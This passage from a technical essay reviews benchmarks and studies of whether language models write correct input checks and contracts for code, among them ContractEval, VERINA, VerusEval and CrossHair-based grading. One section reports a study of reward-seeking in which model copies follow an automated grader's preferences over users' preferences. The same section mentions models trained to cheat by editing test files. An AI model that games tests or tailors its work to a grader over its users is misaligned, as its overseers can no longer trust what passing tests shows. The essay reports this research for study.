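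As a result, the cone function gets the same score with or without its assertions. Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) argued in *Do Large Language Models Respect Contracts?*, an early version of the ContractEval paper, that such benchmarks overstate code quality. A correct check doesn't raise a program's score, and one that is too strict can lower it by making the program fail a valid test. If a company trains a model by rewarding programs that pass tests like these, the model has a slight incentive to leave checks out.

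### How ContractEval builds its bad inputs

ContractEval, which Lim and colleagues published in July 2026, includes contract-violating inputs, which the other benchmarks discard. Its 364 tasks come from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each task has a description rewritten to state the preconditions, a reference solution with assertions, and a set of inputs that violate the contract.

Good invalid test inputs are hard to write. An input can break any combination of one or more conditions, so a task with n conditions has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of violations. Ideally, the tests would include, for each set, an input that breaks only those conditions. A language model working alone often fails to produce such inputs. For example, one HumanEval+ task requires a list whose items are all text and contain only digits. When asked for inputs that break only the text condition, a model suggested `[123, "456"]`.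 But Python's digit check works only on text, so the number 123 can't satisfy the digit condition either.

Lim and colleagues therefore use the language model o4-mini to translate the assertions into a formal language and an SMT solver to find the inputs. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy every logical condition in a list, or reports that no such values exist. To find a cone where only the height is invalid, the solver receives the two type conditions, r > 0, and the negation of h > 0. It might return r = 3 and h = −4.

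To measure how well an input hits its target, the researchers compare the set V of conditions it was supposed to break with the set F that it does break:

specificity = |F ∩ V| / |F ∪ V|

The specificity score divides the number of conditions that are both targeted and broken by the number that are targeted, broken or both. If the target is only r > 0, the input r = −3, h = −4 breaks one extra condition and scores 1/2. The language model alone and the combined method each broke nearly every condition with at least one input, but the combined method scored much higher on specificity.

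A filter then runs the reference solution twice on each input. The solution must raise an `AssertionError` with the assertions in place and run to the end without them. The researchers also removed tasks whose assertions didn't match the description, which left 364 of the original 542 tasks.

### The cone function's 15 combinations

The cone function has four conditions, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible sets of violations. Seven of them are impossible for the solver. Text can't be greater than zero, so an input that breaks the type condition on r always breaks r > 0 as well, and the same goes for h. (In Python, the fraction `Fraction(3, 1)` would break only the type condition, but the solver's template has no fractions of that type.) The other eight sets are possible:

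| What is wrong | Example (r, h) | Result without assertions |
|---|---|---|
| r is not positive | (−3, 4) | −47.12 |
| h is not positive | (3, −4) | 47.12 |
| Neither is positive | (−3, −4) | −47.12 |
| r is not a number | ("b", 4) | `TypeError` |
| h is not a number | (3, "b") | `TypeError` |
| r is not a number, h is not positive | ("b", −4) | `TypeError` |
| r is not positive, h is not a number | (−3, "b") | `TypeError` |
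| Neither is a number | ("b", "b") | `TypeError` |

All eight inputs fail an assertion when the assertions run. Without the assertions, Python still stops on the last five, so the filter removes those. Three of the 15 sets are left, all involving the wrong sign.

The main score is the *contract satisfaction rate*, where "contract" again means only the preconditions. For one task it is

satisfaction = contract-violating inputs that the program rejects / all contract-violating inputs for the task

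and a model's score is the average over its tasks. Suppose the cone task has one input for each of the three remaining sets. A program that checks only r > 0 rejects (−3, 4) and (−3, −4) but accepts (3, −4), so it scores 67%. A program that checks both signs and neither type scores 100%. This is reasonable, since the missing type checks make little difference here.

The method also misses some invalid inputs, because the solver works with ordinary mathematical numbers and never generates infinity or NaN. A cone function that rejects `r <= 0` but lets NaN through would still get full marks.

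### What five open models did

Lim and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Phi-4, Phi-4-plus and Qwen 3, with one program per task and three kinds of prompt:

- With only the task description, the models reached a pass@1 of 75–82% and a satisfaction rate of 0%.
- When the description also stated the preconditions, satisfaction rose to 23–41%.
- When the prompt also included a few contract-violating inputs and the error each should cause, satisfaction reached 49–53%, while pass@1 fell to 70–73%.

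A program that is broken anyway may crash on a bad input by accident, so the researchers also looked only at programs that passed every functional test. The last two columns of this table give the satisfaction rate for those programs:

| Model | pass@1 with examples | Satisfaction with examples | Working programs, preconditions stated | Working programs, examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 52.7% | 32.9% | 56.8% |
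| Gemma 3 | 69.6% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 54.3% |
| Phi-4 | 73.0% | 50.7% | 52.0% | 61.8% |
| Phi-4-plus | 73.2% | 50.9% | 49.6% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 69.7% | 51.8% | 30.1% | 58.8% |

Stating the preconditions had a much larger effect on the two Phi models than on the other three. Adding examples brought the results of all five close together. This suggests that the models differ less in their ability to write checks than in how likely they are to write one when the prompt only states a precondition.

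The wording of the prompts supports that reading. One task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, and its rewritten description adds that the first input "must be a non-empty string". A programmer could take this as an instruction to reject empty strings or as a promise that there won't be any. The second interpretation is standard under Meyer's contract. The score of 23–41% therefore partly measures how the models interpret the word "must".

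Even when the prompt showed a bad input and the error it should cause, the models' programs accepted about half of the bad inputs. Lim and colleagues report that 51–59% of working programs rejected every bad input for their task, although elsewhere they describe the same numbers as an average satisfaction rate. If the first description is right, the other working programs must reject very few bad inputs, because the average share rejected across all working programs is only slightly higher, at 54–62%. A reviewer would then have a fairly easy job, because a program with no checks is easier to spot than one with a check missing.

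### What the 0% measures

A score of exactly zero is suspicious, because models sometimes write checks such as `if n < 0: raise ValueError` without being asked. Five models each wrote one program for each of 364 tasks, or 1,820 programs in total. If an explicit check counted as a rejection, at least a few of these programs would probably have succeeded.

Lim and colleagues are inconsistent about which errors count toward the satisfaction rate. In one place they describe the rate as measuring whether a program raises an `AssertionError`. In an appendix they write that a program should raise an error, "e.g., by triggering an assertion", which would allow a `ValueError`. They also warn that a broken program may seem to reject an input because it crashes, which makes sense only if any error counts.

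The test most likely counted only `AssertionError` as a rejection, because the score with the plain prompt was 0%. Roughly a fifth of those programs failed their functional tests, and some of them would presumably crash on bad inputs too, so the score would be above zero if any crash counted. If so, the 0% means that the models didn't write effective assertions unless prompted, but it doesn't show how often they wrote explicit checks, which may well be more common.

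Security guidance tells programmers to validate input with explicit checks, not with `assert`. A cone function that begins with `if not (r > 0 and h > 0): raise ValueError("invalid inputs")` follows that guidance, but would score 0% if only an `AssertionError` counts. The prompts with examples also steer models towards `assert`, the weaker form, because they show an `AssertionError` as the expected result. Running the resulting programs in optimised mode would remove nearly all of their checks.

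In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was given only the preconditions and wrote the character-removing function with two assertions about length, `len(s) > 0` and `len(char) == 1`, and no type checks. When the prompt included the bad input `remove_Occ(2.0, 3.0)`, it added assertions that both inputs are strings. The researchers present the second program as more robust, but Python already stops the first one on that input, because `len(2.0)` raises a `TypeError`. The new assertions mostly change which error the caller sees.

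The five models are another reason for caution. The researchers ran them on two workstation graphics cards, which can't hold the full DeepSeek-R1, so they presumably used one of its smaller versions. All five belong to families released by spring 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. A more capable model might add a check for "must be positive" more often, or less often if it interprets the phrase to mean that the caller will ensure the value is positive.

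The benchmark also relies heavily on o4-mini, which rewrote the descriptions, translated the assertions for the solver and judged whether the assertions matched the tasks. If it misread a precondition, the mistake could affect both the prompt and the test. The filter limits the effect of such mistakes because it runs every bad input against the reference solution and doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

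High scores on single functions would not show that a model checks inputs adequately in whole programs either. An agent that put four assertions in every function would do well on ContractEval but might still fail to check the one file that comes from an untrusted source.

### The cost in correctness

Adding examples to the prompt lowered pass@1 by about 6 percentage points on average, to 92% of its level with the plain prompt. Lim and colleagues illustrate the loss with a HumanEval+ task that sums a list of integers after changing some of them. The function must square each integer whose index is a multiple of 3, and cube each integer whose index is a multiple of 4 but not of 3, with indices starting at 0.

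Given the preconditions but no examples, a model solved the task correctly and wrote no checks. When given examples too, it wrote assertions that the input is a list and that every item is a whole number, but got the sum wrong. The new program squared a number only if its position was a multiple of 3 and not of 4, so it left numbers at positions such as 0 and 12 unchanged. For the list `[3]`, it returns 3 instead of 9, and every assertion passes. The program now rejects bad inputs but gives wrong answers for good ones, which is worse for most users because good inputs are usually far more common.

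The researchers suggest that the model divides its reasoning capacity between the two jobs. This may be true, but a single pair of programs can't show it, because a model can also make this mistake on a second attempt at the same prompt. The average drop across five models is better evidence that something about the longer prompt hurts performance. The cause could be the extra work of writing checks or the examples of errors in the middle of the description.

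When the models first solved the task and then revised their program to add the checks, pass@1 rose by an average of 1.8 points over the single prompt with examples. This recovered less than a third of the lost correctness. Phi-4-plus gained the most, rising from 73.2% to 77.4%. However, the revised programs included fewer of the checks, and satisfaction fell by about 3 points.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering had mixed results. Gemma 3 improved slightly on both measures, while DeepSeek-R1's satisfaction rate fell from 52.7% to 35.0%. Phi-4's pass@1 dropped to 3.7%, and Phi-4-plus's to zero. The zero probably reflects a problem with the form of the output rather than an inability to program. The researchers limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), and a model that used them all on reasoning would not have reached the code.

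### How beliefs about graders affect error handling

Models also differ in how they handle errors, and this depends partly on what they believe will earn a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this with three features of Python code. Two concern appearance (how a program builds a list and which quotation marks it uses), and the third is error handling. The "defensive" style catches an error with `try` and `except` and returns a fallback value, while the "offensive" style fails fast with an `assert` or a `raise`.

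The study tested whether a model follows its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training, even when people want something else. Telling a model the grader's preferences in the prompt is an unreliable test, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and act accordingly. The researchers instead trained copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, that presented the preferences as facts. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences.

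For error handling, the design works like this:

1. One copy of a model reads documents in which the grader prefers `try` and `except`, while users prefer code that fails fast.
2. Another copy reads documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses `try` and `except`.

The *gap* is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the first copy used `try` and `except` in 60% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. The two sides need opposing preferences because a model that learned only that graders like `try` and `except` might conclude that users like it too, and write it to please users. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law in place of the users. Each copy learned from about 9,200 documents, half for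 each side.

To combine features, the researchers converted the rates into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 2% to 6% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 75%. The scale makes features with different starting rates comparable, but it also makes the results noisy for a feature that a model almost never uses.

The results specific to error handling come from two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of each to cheat on programming tasks by rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and both versions learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues found that, on short Python tasks, both cheating versions followed the grader's preference on error handling more strongly than the originals did. The study's most striking result, an average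 gap that grew from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, is for list-building rather than error handling.

The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On the same short tasks, each version's choice of error handling most strongly followed the preferences of the party it was trained to please. This is a useful check on the method, because the researchers knew in advance which party that was.

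The documents a model learned from did not always affect its error handling. In a longer task that required the model to promise not to use a certain editing tool, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote `try` and `except`, whatever its documents had taught it. Its written reasoning connected one of the parties with a preferred style in only about 1% of those runs. A belief that a model doesn't recall while it works seems to have little influence on its code.

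For OpenAI's o3, the study reports only the average over the three features. The researchers tested four snapshots of the model, taken from a training run that had no safety training, on 14 sets of coding tasks. Their statistical model gave a probability of nearly 100% that the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest, against all three of the other parties. The trend was weak or uncertain on some sets of tasks. The three features behaved similarly in the open models, so error handling probably contributed to the trend in o3, but the rise in the average could also have come from the other two.

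Højmark and colleagues chose these features because they considered them neutral matters of style with no correct answer. Quotation marks are neutral in this sense, but whether error handling is depends on the program. In the sheet-metal example, returning a fallback value led to a wrong order that a failed assertion would have prevented. A model that adopts the defensive style to please a grader could therefore make a program less safe without causing any test to fail.

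This study comes close to testing Parris's suggestion that training teaches models to hide failures. But Parris blamed human raters who dislike crashes, while this study used fictional documents about automated graders. It shows that a model's belief about its grader can change how it handles errors, but it doesn't show which style real graders reward, or that the finished o3 writes fewer checks because of its training.

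A company that wants more input checks could add contract-violating inputs to its training tests, so that a program has to reject them to earn full reward. This would probably work for a model that follows its grader, on tasks that resemble the training. But such a model might write the checks only where it expects them to be graded, and omit them from code that nobody reads closely, where they are needed most.

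## Whether the checks that models write are correct

The argument's fifth premise is that the assertions state the right condition. On short exercises, the better models of 2025 wrote correct preconditions most of the time. When they got one wrong, it more often accepted bad inputs than rejected good ones. Accepting bad inputs is usually the worse mistake in a safety check.

### How researchers grade a condition

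To grade a condition P that a model has written, researchers need a reference condition P₀ that they take to be correct. They then test whether P accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones.

Suppose a model writes `r >= 0 and h > 0` for the cone function. This accepts the valid cone (3, 4) and rejects (−3, 4), so it passes both tests, but it also admits a radius of zero. Only a test with r = 0 reveals the mistake. A proof covers every input at once, and it has two parts:

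- P₀ implies P: the condition accepts every valid input, so it isn't too strict.
- P implies P₀: the condition accepts only valid inputs, so it isn't too weak.

For `r >= 0 and h > 0`, the first statement is true and the second is false. Both parts are necessary because a grader that tried only valid inputs would give full marks to the condition `True`, which rejects nothing, and one that tried only invalid inputs would give full marks to `False`, which rejects everything.

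*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines tests and proofs. The benchmark has 189 tasks in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One task is to remove the item at position k from a list, counting from 0, so the precondition is that k is less than the list's size. For a list of five items, the condition `k < size - 1` wrongly rejects position 4, and `k < size + 1` wrongly admits position 5.

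The grader first uses a language model to try to prove each implication, and falls back on tests if the proof fails. Proofs confirmed fewer than 4% of the contracts written by o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, while 51.0% and 41.6%, respectively, passed the tests. The researchers inspected 20 contracts that had passed the tests without a proof, and agreed with the tests on all 20.

Tests can miss a wrong postcondition if they don't include the inputs that expose the error. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) handwrote tests for 40 Python tasks that exercised every branch of each program, then used a tool to generate about 3,000 more. Of the postconditions by Claude 3.7 that had passed the handwritten tests, the extra tests showed that 32 (9.6%) were wrong.

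### What "sound" and "complete" mean

Papers on this subject grade contracts as "sound" and "complete", but they don't agree on what the words mean. Ye and colleagues call a contract sound if it requires at least as much of the program as the reference does. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word the same way. A weaker precondition requires more of the program, because the program then has to handle more inputs. A precondition can therefore be "sound" in this sense and still allow every bad input.

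Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, call a contract sound if every violation of it is a real bug in the program. A precondition that is too weak fails this standard, because it leads to false alarms about inputs that the program never had to handle. They call a contract complete if it exposes every faulty program. For each part of a contract, the terms translate as follows:

| Term | Precondition | Postcondition |
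|---|---|---|
| "Sound" in Ye and colleagues and Wang and colleagues | Not too strict | Not too weak |
| "Complete" in Ye and colleagues and Wang and colleagues | Not too weak | Not too strict |
| "Sound" in Richter and Wehrheim | Not too weak | Not too strict |
| "Complete" in Richter and Wehrheim | Not too strict | Not too weak |

The "complete" scores in the first two papers and the "sound" scores in the third measure how well a model's input checks keep bad data out.

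### An early tool graded on resemblance

An earlier project graded assertions without running them. In *Assertions for Production Code*, Torkamani, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built ASSERTIFY, a tool that asks a language model to add assertions to existing Java code. They removed the developers' assertions from 983 methods (Java's functions) in popular open-source projects and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o write new ones.

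With the best combination of model and prompt, 97.4% of the resulting methods were syntactically valid Java and 83.5% compiled. The researchers compared the new assertions with the developers' using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The best average was 0.526.

These scores show that the assertions looked plausible. In one method, the developer had asserted that the sum of two numbers was even. GPT-4, with the most detailed prompt, wrote an assertion that both inputs were not null. This compiles and may be worth checking, but it would never catch an odd sum. Close resemblance can also mislead, since `r > 0` and `r < 0` differ by one character but accept opposite inputs.

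### Contracts written from a description

Richter and Wehrheim tested what the contracts do. They gave three models the 164 tasks of HumanEval+, and each model saw a function's name, inputs and description but not its code. It wrote ten contracts per task as Python assertions. The researchers graded these first on the benchmark's tests and then with CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break a condition:

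| Model | Correct on the tests | No fault found by CrossHair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 73.6% | 66.7% |

The numbers are averages for a single attempt. HumanEval+ keeps only valid inputs, so its tests can't reveal a precondition that is too weak. CrossHair can, and found that 10.4 to 12.4% of the contracts accepted inputs that the reference precondition rejects. CrossHair had 60 seconds per contract and usually can't prove that no fault exists, so the true share may be higher.

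This search doesn't catch preconditions that are too strict, because CrossHair never examines the inputs they exclude. Even a contract with the precondition `False`, which excludes every input, would pass. To test whether the contracts were also strong enough to expose bugs, the researchers ran CrossHair on faulty programs for the same tasks, with a median of 55 per task. Even with ten attempts, the models produced a contract that passed the first search and exposed every faulty program for only 58 to 69 of the 164 tasks. Part of the shortfall was due to CrossHair's limits, since the number rose to between 80 and 92 when the researchers supplied inputs known to trigger the bugs.

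Ye and colleagues report the two kinds of mistake in preconditions separately. These are five of the ten general-purpose models they tested:

| Model | Too weak | Too strict | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.6% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| o4-mini | 10.7% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.0 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 1.8% | 19.8% |

All ten models wrote preconditions that were too weak more often than ones that were too strict. The prompt probably contributed by asking for a precondition "as permissive as possible". The researchers presumably meant that it should exclude no valid input, but the phrase could also lead a model to leave conditions out. A prompt that asked for protection against bad data might produce stricter preconditions.

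Postconditions are harder for models to write than preconditions. The best model, o3, wrote a whole contract that passed the grader for 52.3% of the tasks. Only 1.8% of o3's postconditions were graded too weak and 2.3% too strict, but 23.1% didn't compile, and grading was inconclusive for about one in six. Prasetya and colleagues also found preconditions easier in their test of 24 models, though the preconditions in their tasks were mostly simple. No model solved all 40 tasks.

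The precondition results matter most for input checks, and they are fairly encouraging. Lean is also unfamiliar to most models, and many of the failures would not occur in Python. But if each function has a 5% chance of a precondition that is too weak, a program with a hundred functions would have about five weak preconditions.

### When a verifier accepts the contract

A proof shows only that a program meets its contract, so Wang and colleagues examined the contracts in files accepted by Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. In one task, the program had to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. A model's contract required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. For the collection [1, 2] and [3], the contract would allow the answer [9].

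The researchers used five models and four ways of organising their work to generate 13,716 files for 762 tasks, each file containing a program, a contract and a proof. Verus accepted 7,134 of them, of which 7,081 contained the function that the task asked for. The researchers put those 7,081 through three further checks:

1. Is the contract trivial, with a precondition that is always false or a postcondition that is always true?
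2. Does it give the right verdict on a set of example inputs and outputs?
3. Can Verus prove that it is equivalent to the reference contract?

Of the 7,081 files, 2,995 (42.3%) passed all three checks. At least one check flagged another 3,790, and the remaining 296 had a check that didn't finish.

More than half of the accepted contracts were flagged, but about 24% is a better estimate of how many were demonstrably wrong when judged against the reference. For 55.0% of the flagged files, the only evidence was that Verus had failed to prove equivalence, which can happen even when two contracts are equivalent. The remaining flagged files, which make up the 24%, were mostly flagged because of a specific example that the contract got wrong or a proof that the contract was trivial.

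As in the Lean results, more of the failed proofs concerned whether the precondition was too weak than whether it was too strict. In 51.1% of the 3,765 files that failed the comparison with the reference, Verus couldn't prove that the precondition was strong enough, and in 16.2% it couldn't prove that the precondition wasn't too strict.

Weak preconditions are also harder to catch with tests. Wang and colleagues took contracts that matched their references and changed one condition at a time. Their examples caught 391 of the 394 preconditions made too strict, but only 46 of the 62 made too weak. In one task, they deleted the condition N > 0. No test detected this, because every invalid input also broke another condition, which required a list to have length N. This is why ContractEval is meant to generate inputs that break one condition at a time.

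The reference contracts can be wrong too. The researchers picked out 61 that looked suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36. One of these, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, had lost the requirement that the result be in the array, apparently in translation from another language. Eleven accepted contracts from five models included that requirement and failed the comparison because of it. After the researchers repaired the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it.

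### The argument from shared error

All these studies judge a contract against a reference that someone else wrote. An agent's own program usually has no such reference, and the same model often writes both the code and its checks. The argument that such checks offer little protection has three premises:

1. The model writes the code and the check from the same understanding of the task.
2. That understanding is wrong.
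3. The check tests only whether the program fits that understanding.

If all three are true, the program passes its check, and the pass is no evidence that the model understood the task.

Suppose a workshop keeps a file of cones, listed by the width of the base and the height. It asks a model for a function that computes the metal for each cone, and the model mistakes the width for the radius:

```
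def metal(width, height):
    assert width > 0 and height > 0
    l = math.sqrt(width * width + height * height)
    area = math.pi * width * l
    assert area > math.pi * width * height
    return area
```

A cone 6 wide and 4 high has a radius of 3, so it needs 47.12 units of metal. The function returns 135.93, and both assertions pass. The second assertion relies on a true fact about cones but, like the calculation, uses the width instead of the radius. Every cone in the file passes, and the workshop orders too much metal for all of them.

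The argument applies to misunderstandings, not to slips such as multiplying by the height instead of l, which the second assertion still catches. Running the check on real data also reveals some misunderstandings. Suppose a function receives discounts in percent, but the model wrote it for fractions and asserted that the discount lies between 0 and 1. The first customer with a 20% discount triggers the assertion, because the input is 20. But a 0.5% discount is entered as 0.5, which satisfies the assertion, and the function halves the price.

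How much protection is left depends on how often the check shares the code's mistake. Let a be the probability that the code contains a misunderstanding, and s the probability that the check shares it when it does. If a check that doesn't share the mistake always catches it, the share of programs with an undetected misunderstanding is

a × s

Suppose the code misunderstands the task in 10% of programs (a = 10%). If the check goes wrong independently at the same rate, it misses 10% of those misunderstandings (s = 10%), and 1% of all programs have an undetected misunderstanding. If the code and the check always share their mistakes, the check misses every misunderstanding (s = 100%), and 10% of programs have an undetected one, the same as with no check.

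### Do separate attempts fail independently?

An obvious remedy is to have the model write the check without seeing the code. Ye and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this. From the same descriptions, o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and a correct contract for 52.3%. If the two results were independent, both would be correct for 38.0% of tasks (0.726 × 0.523). Both were correct for 41.2%, so failures coincided slightly more often than they would by chance.

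This is weak evidence that s is small. Of o3's programs, 25.8% didn't compile and only 1.6% compiled but failed a test, so nearly all the failures came from trouble with Lean. There were few misunderstandings that could also have appeared in the contract.

Checks written after the code may also inherit its bugs. Richter and Wehrheim, and Prasetya and colleagues, warn of this risk in contracts inferred from a program. A model that describes what `metal` does, for example, would write that the area is π times the width times l. Ye and colleagues found that showing models their own code first had little effect, with o4-mini's share of correct contracts going from 51.0% to 50.7%. But here too, most of the faulty code didn't compile, which left few logical errors to copy.

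Separately written checks had their clearest success on code written by people. Richter and Wehrheim had models write contracts for programs with 31 known bugs, using only the programs' descriptions. With each model's contracts, CrossHair found 14 of the 19 bugs it could find with contracts written by people. One function was meant to convert the time on a 24-hour clock into the angles of the clock's hands, but its programmer had forgotten about the hours from noon onwards. Because GPT-5 wrote its contract without seeing the code, it was not exposed to this mistake, and its contract revealed the bug at 12:00.

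Having a second model write the check might help in the same way, but different models have learned from much of the same text. In one of Prasetya and colleagues' tasks, a program has to return the string with the longest "stutter", defined in the description as a run of the same letter, so "ii" is a stutter and "11" is not. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 both wrote postconditions that didn't require the repeated character to be a letter, and both failed the same kind of test. If one model had written the program and the other the check, the program could have returned a string of repeated digits and still passed.

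The researchers remark that a person might miss this too. The example comes from the only task that none of the 24 models solved. It shows that two models can share a mistake, but a single example can't show how often they do. In the array example, by contrast, five models agreed with one another and the reference was wrong. Agreement between models is therefore some evidence that a condition is right, but models can also agree on a natural misreading.

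Researchers could measure s directly by giving models tasks with known traps and counting how often a second model's check accepts code from a model that fell into one. None of these studies did that.

### Writing the contract before the code

Another proposal is to write the contract first, so that the model has to work out what the program should do before it decides how. Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Specifications, Better Code*, tested this on 1,007 competition problems with five open models. In the simplest version, a model writes a contract from the task description and then writes the program with both in view. In the second version, the researchers first trained a copy of the model on about 2,000 good contracts and used that copy to write the contract. In the third, the trained copy also checked and repaired its contract before the original model wrote the program.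 The table gives pass@1:

| Model | No contract | Contract first | Trained contract writer | Training and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 14.6% | 15.6% | 16.7% | 17.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 18.0% | 18.7% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 15.6% | 15.9% | 16.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 15.8% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.7% | 19.8% | 20.6% | 21.2% |

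Writing a contract first helped every model, but only slightly. For Qwen3.5, the gain was one extra problem out of 1,007, which could easily be chance. Training and repair brought the total gain to between 1.5 and 3.3 percentage points.

The contracts were often wrong. Two of the researchers read the final contracts and judged 176 to 426 of each model's 1,007 to be correct. Programs written from correct contracts passed 25 to 36% of the time, while programs written from any group of defective contracts passed at most 19% of the time. Difficult problems probably account for part of this gap, since they make errors more likely in both the contract and the program.

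Contract-first generation doesn't make errors in the contract and the code independent, because the model writes the code partly from the contract. In one problem, the program had to add up a value over every unbroken stretch of a list. DeepSeek-Coder's contract described this correctly in words, but its formula computed the value only once. The program then made the same mistake, so an assertion based on the formula would have passed.

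Asking the model to check its own contract removes only some of these errors. For Qwen3.5, the researchers compared the model's verdicts with their own on all 1,007 contracts. The model missed 185 of the 481 that needed repair and wrongly flagged 211 of the 526 that didn't. It was right 60.7% of the time, while accepting every contract would have been right 52.2% of the time. The researchers warn that the model's errors in writing and judging the contracts may be correlated, because the same trained copy did both.

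A contract written before the code is therefore a poor test of whether the model understood the task. In the workshop example, such a contract would state the area in terms of the width, and the code would follow it. Someone would find the mistake only by comparing the result with a real cone.

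## Other ways of checking model-written code

An assertion tests one condition at one moment, and whoever starts the program may be able to remove it. Other checks have different weaknesses, which are easier to see side by side:

| Check | How someone can switch it off | Inputs it covers | What a pass shows | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | A setting at start-up | Those that arrive while the program runs | The condition was true at that moment | The code's author and whoever starts the program |
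| Restricted type | Code that bypasses the type | Everything converted to the type | The value has the required form | Whoever defines the type |
| Static scanner | A comment or a setting | None, because it doesn't run the code | The code matches no known bad pattern | Whoever runs the scanner |
| Attack test | Releasing the code without it | Those the tester tries | Those attacks failed | The tester |
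| Proof | An unproved assumption | All that the theorem covers | The code meets the stated goal | Whoever states the theorem |

### Restricted types

The cone function needs its assertions because it accepts any number, including negative ones. If it accepted only a type of value that is always positive, it would have no signs to check. In a 2019 essay, the programmer Alexis King summed up this approach as "parse, don't validate". A function that validates a number passes on the same number, so later code can't tell whether anyone has checked it. A parser returns a new type of value, which the program can create only if the check succeeds:

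```
import math
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Length:
    value: float

    def __post_init__(self):
        if not 0 < self.value < math.inf:
            raise ValueError("not a positive length")

def lateralsurface_cone(r: Length, h: Length) -> float:
    return math.pi * r.value * math.hypot(r.value, h.value)
```

The program converts each input once, where it arrives, with a line such as `r = Length(float(text))`. `Length` raises a `ValueError` if the text is "-3", "inf" or "nan". The check is an ordinary `if` statement, so it also runs in optimised mode. If someone calls `lateralsurface_cone(-3, 4)` directly, a type checker reports the mistake before the program runs. Even without a type checker, the call fails because a plain number has no `value` attribute.

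If the programmer defines `Radius` and `Height` as separate types, a type checker also reports any call that swaps them, which no assertion on r and h could do. But it would not catch the error if a model mistook a cone's width for its radius and wrote `Radius(width)`.

Restricted types work best for facts that stay true, such as a length being positive. An account can close a second after the program creates an `OpenAccount` value for it, so the bank transfer would still need a transaction.

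For larger inputs, programmers often use a *schema library*, which builds the parser from a description of the data. With Pydantic, a popular one for Python, the sheet-metal order could look like this:

```
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field

class Cone(BaseModel):
    r: float = Field(gt=0, allow_inf_nan=False)
    h: float = Field(gt=0, allow_inf_nan=False)

class Order(BaseModel):
    cones: list[Cone]
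```

If the second radius in the file is −3, `Order.model_validate_json(text)` raises an error that names the second cone's `r`. This happens before the program calculates anything, so there is no half-finished work to undo. Pydantic has no global switch that removes these checks, but its `model_construct` method creates an object without them. By default, Pydantic also doesn't check values the program changes later.

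A restricted type would have suited vLLM, where about 20 places call the same unchecked import function. If that function accepted an `ApprovedName` instead of any text, a type checker would report every place that passed an unchecked name, so the developers wouldn't have to remember to add the check at each call.

None of this constrains what a function does with its inputs, so a wrong formula stays wrong when it receives two perfect `Length` values.

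### Static scanners

Static scanners include the linters that flag `assert`. One of them, Bandit, warns about all four assertions in the cone function's reference solution. If someone deletes the assertions, Bandit reports nothing, although the function then accepts a radius of −3.

To measure how many security flaws scanners find in model-written code, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Bandit and a similar tool, Semgrep, on Python programs by three models. The programs came from three benchmarks, each with its own way of judging security. SecEvalPlus has security tests, BaxBench attacks a running web application, and RiskyPy uses a language model as a judge. The table covers only programs that did their job, and each range spans the three models:

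| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Insecure programs with a warning | Programs with a warning that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0–87.3% | 4.2–5.6% | 75.0–83.3% |
| BaxBench | 41.0–66.7% | 32.4–87.5% | 38.6–70.0% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5–58.0% | 80.0–93.8% | 47.6–61.2% |

The scanners missed about 95% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus, where many of the flaws have no telltale pattern in the code. They did far better on RiskyPy, but that benchmark includes only tasks for which a scanner had flagged a model's solution. The 87.5% on BaxBench comes from one model's 12 working applications. All three benchmarks consist of tasks in which security mistakes are likely, so the first column doesn't show how often ordinary model-written code is insecure. Two of the three models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, date from 2024.

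Warnings were also a poor guide to which applications were vulnerable. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of BaxBench applications with a warning, compared with 41.0% of all working applications.

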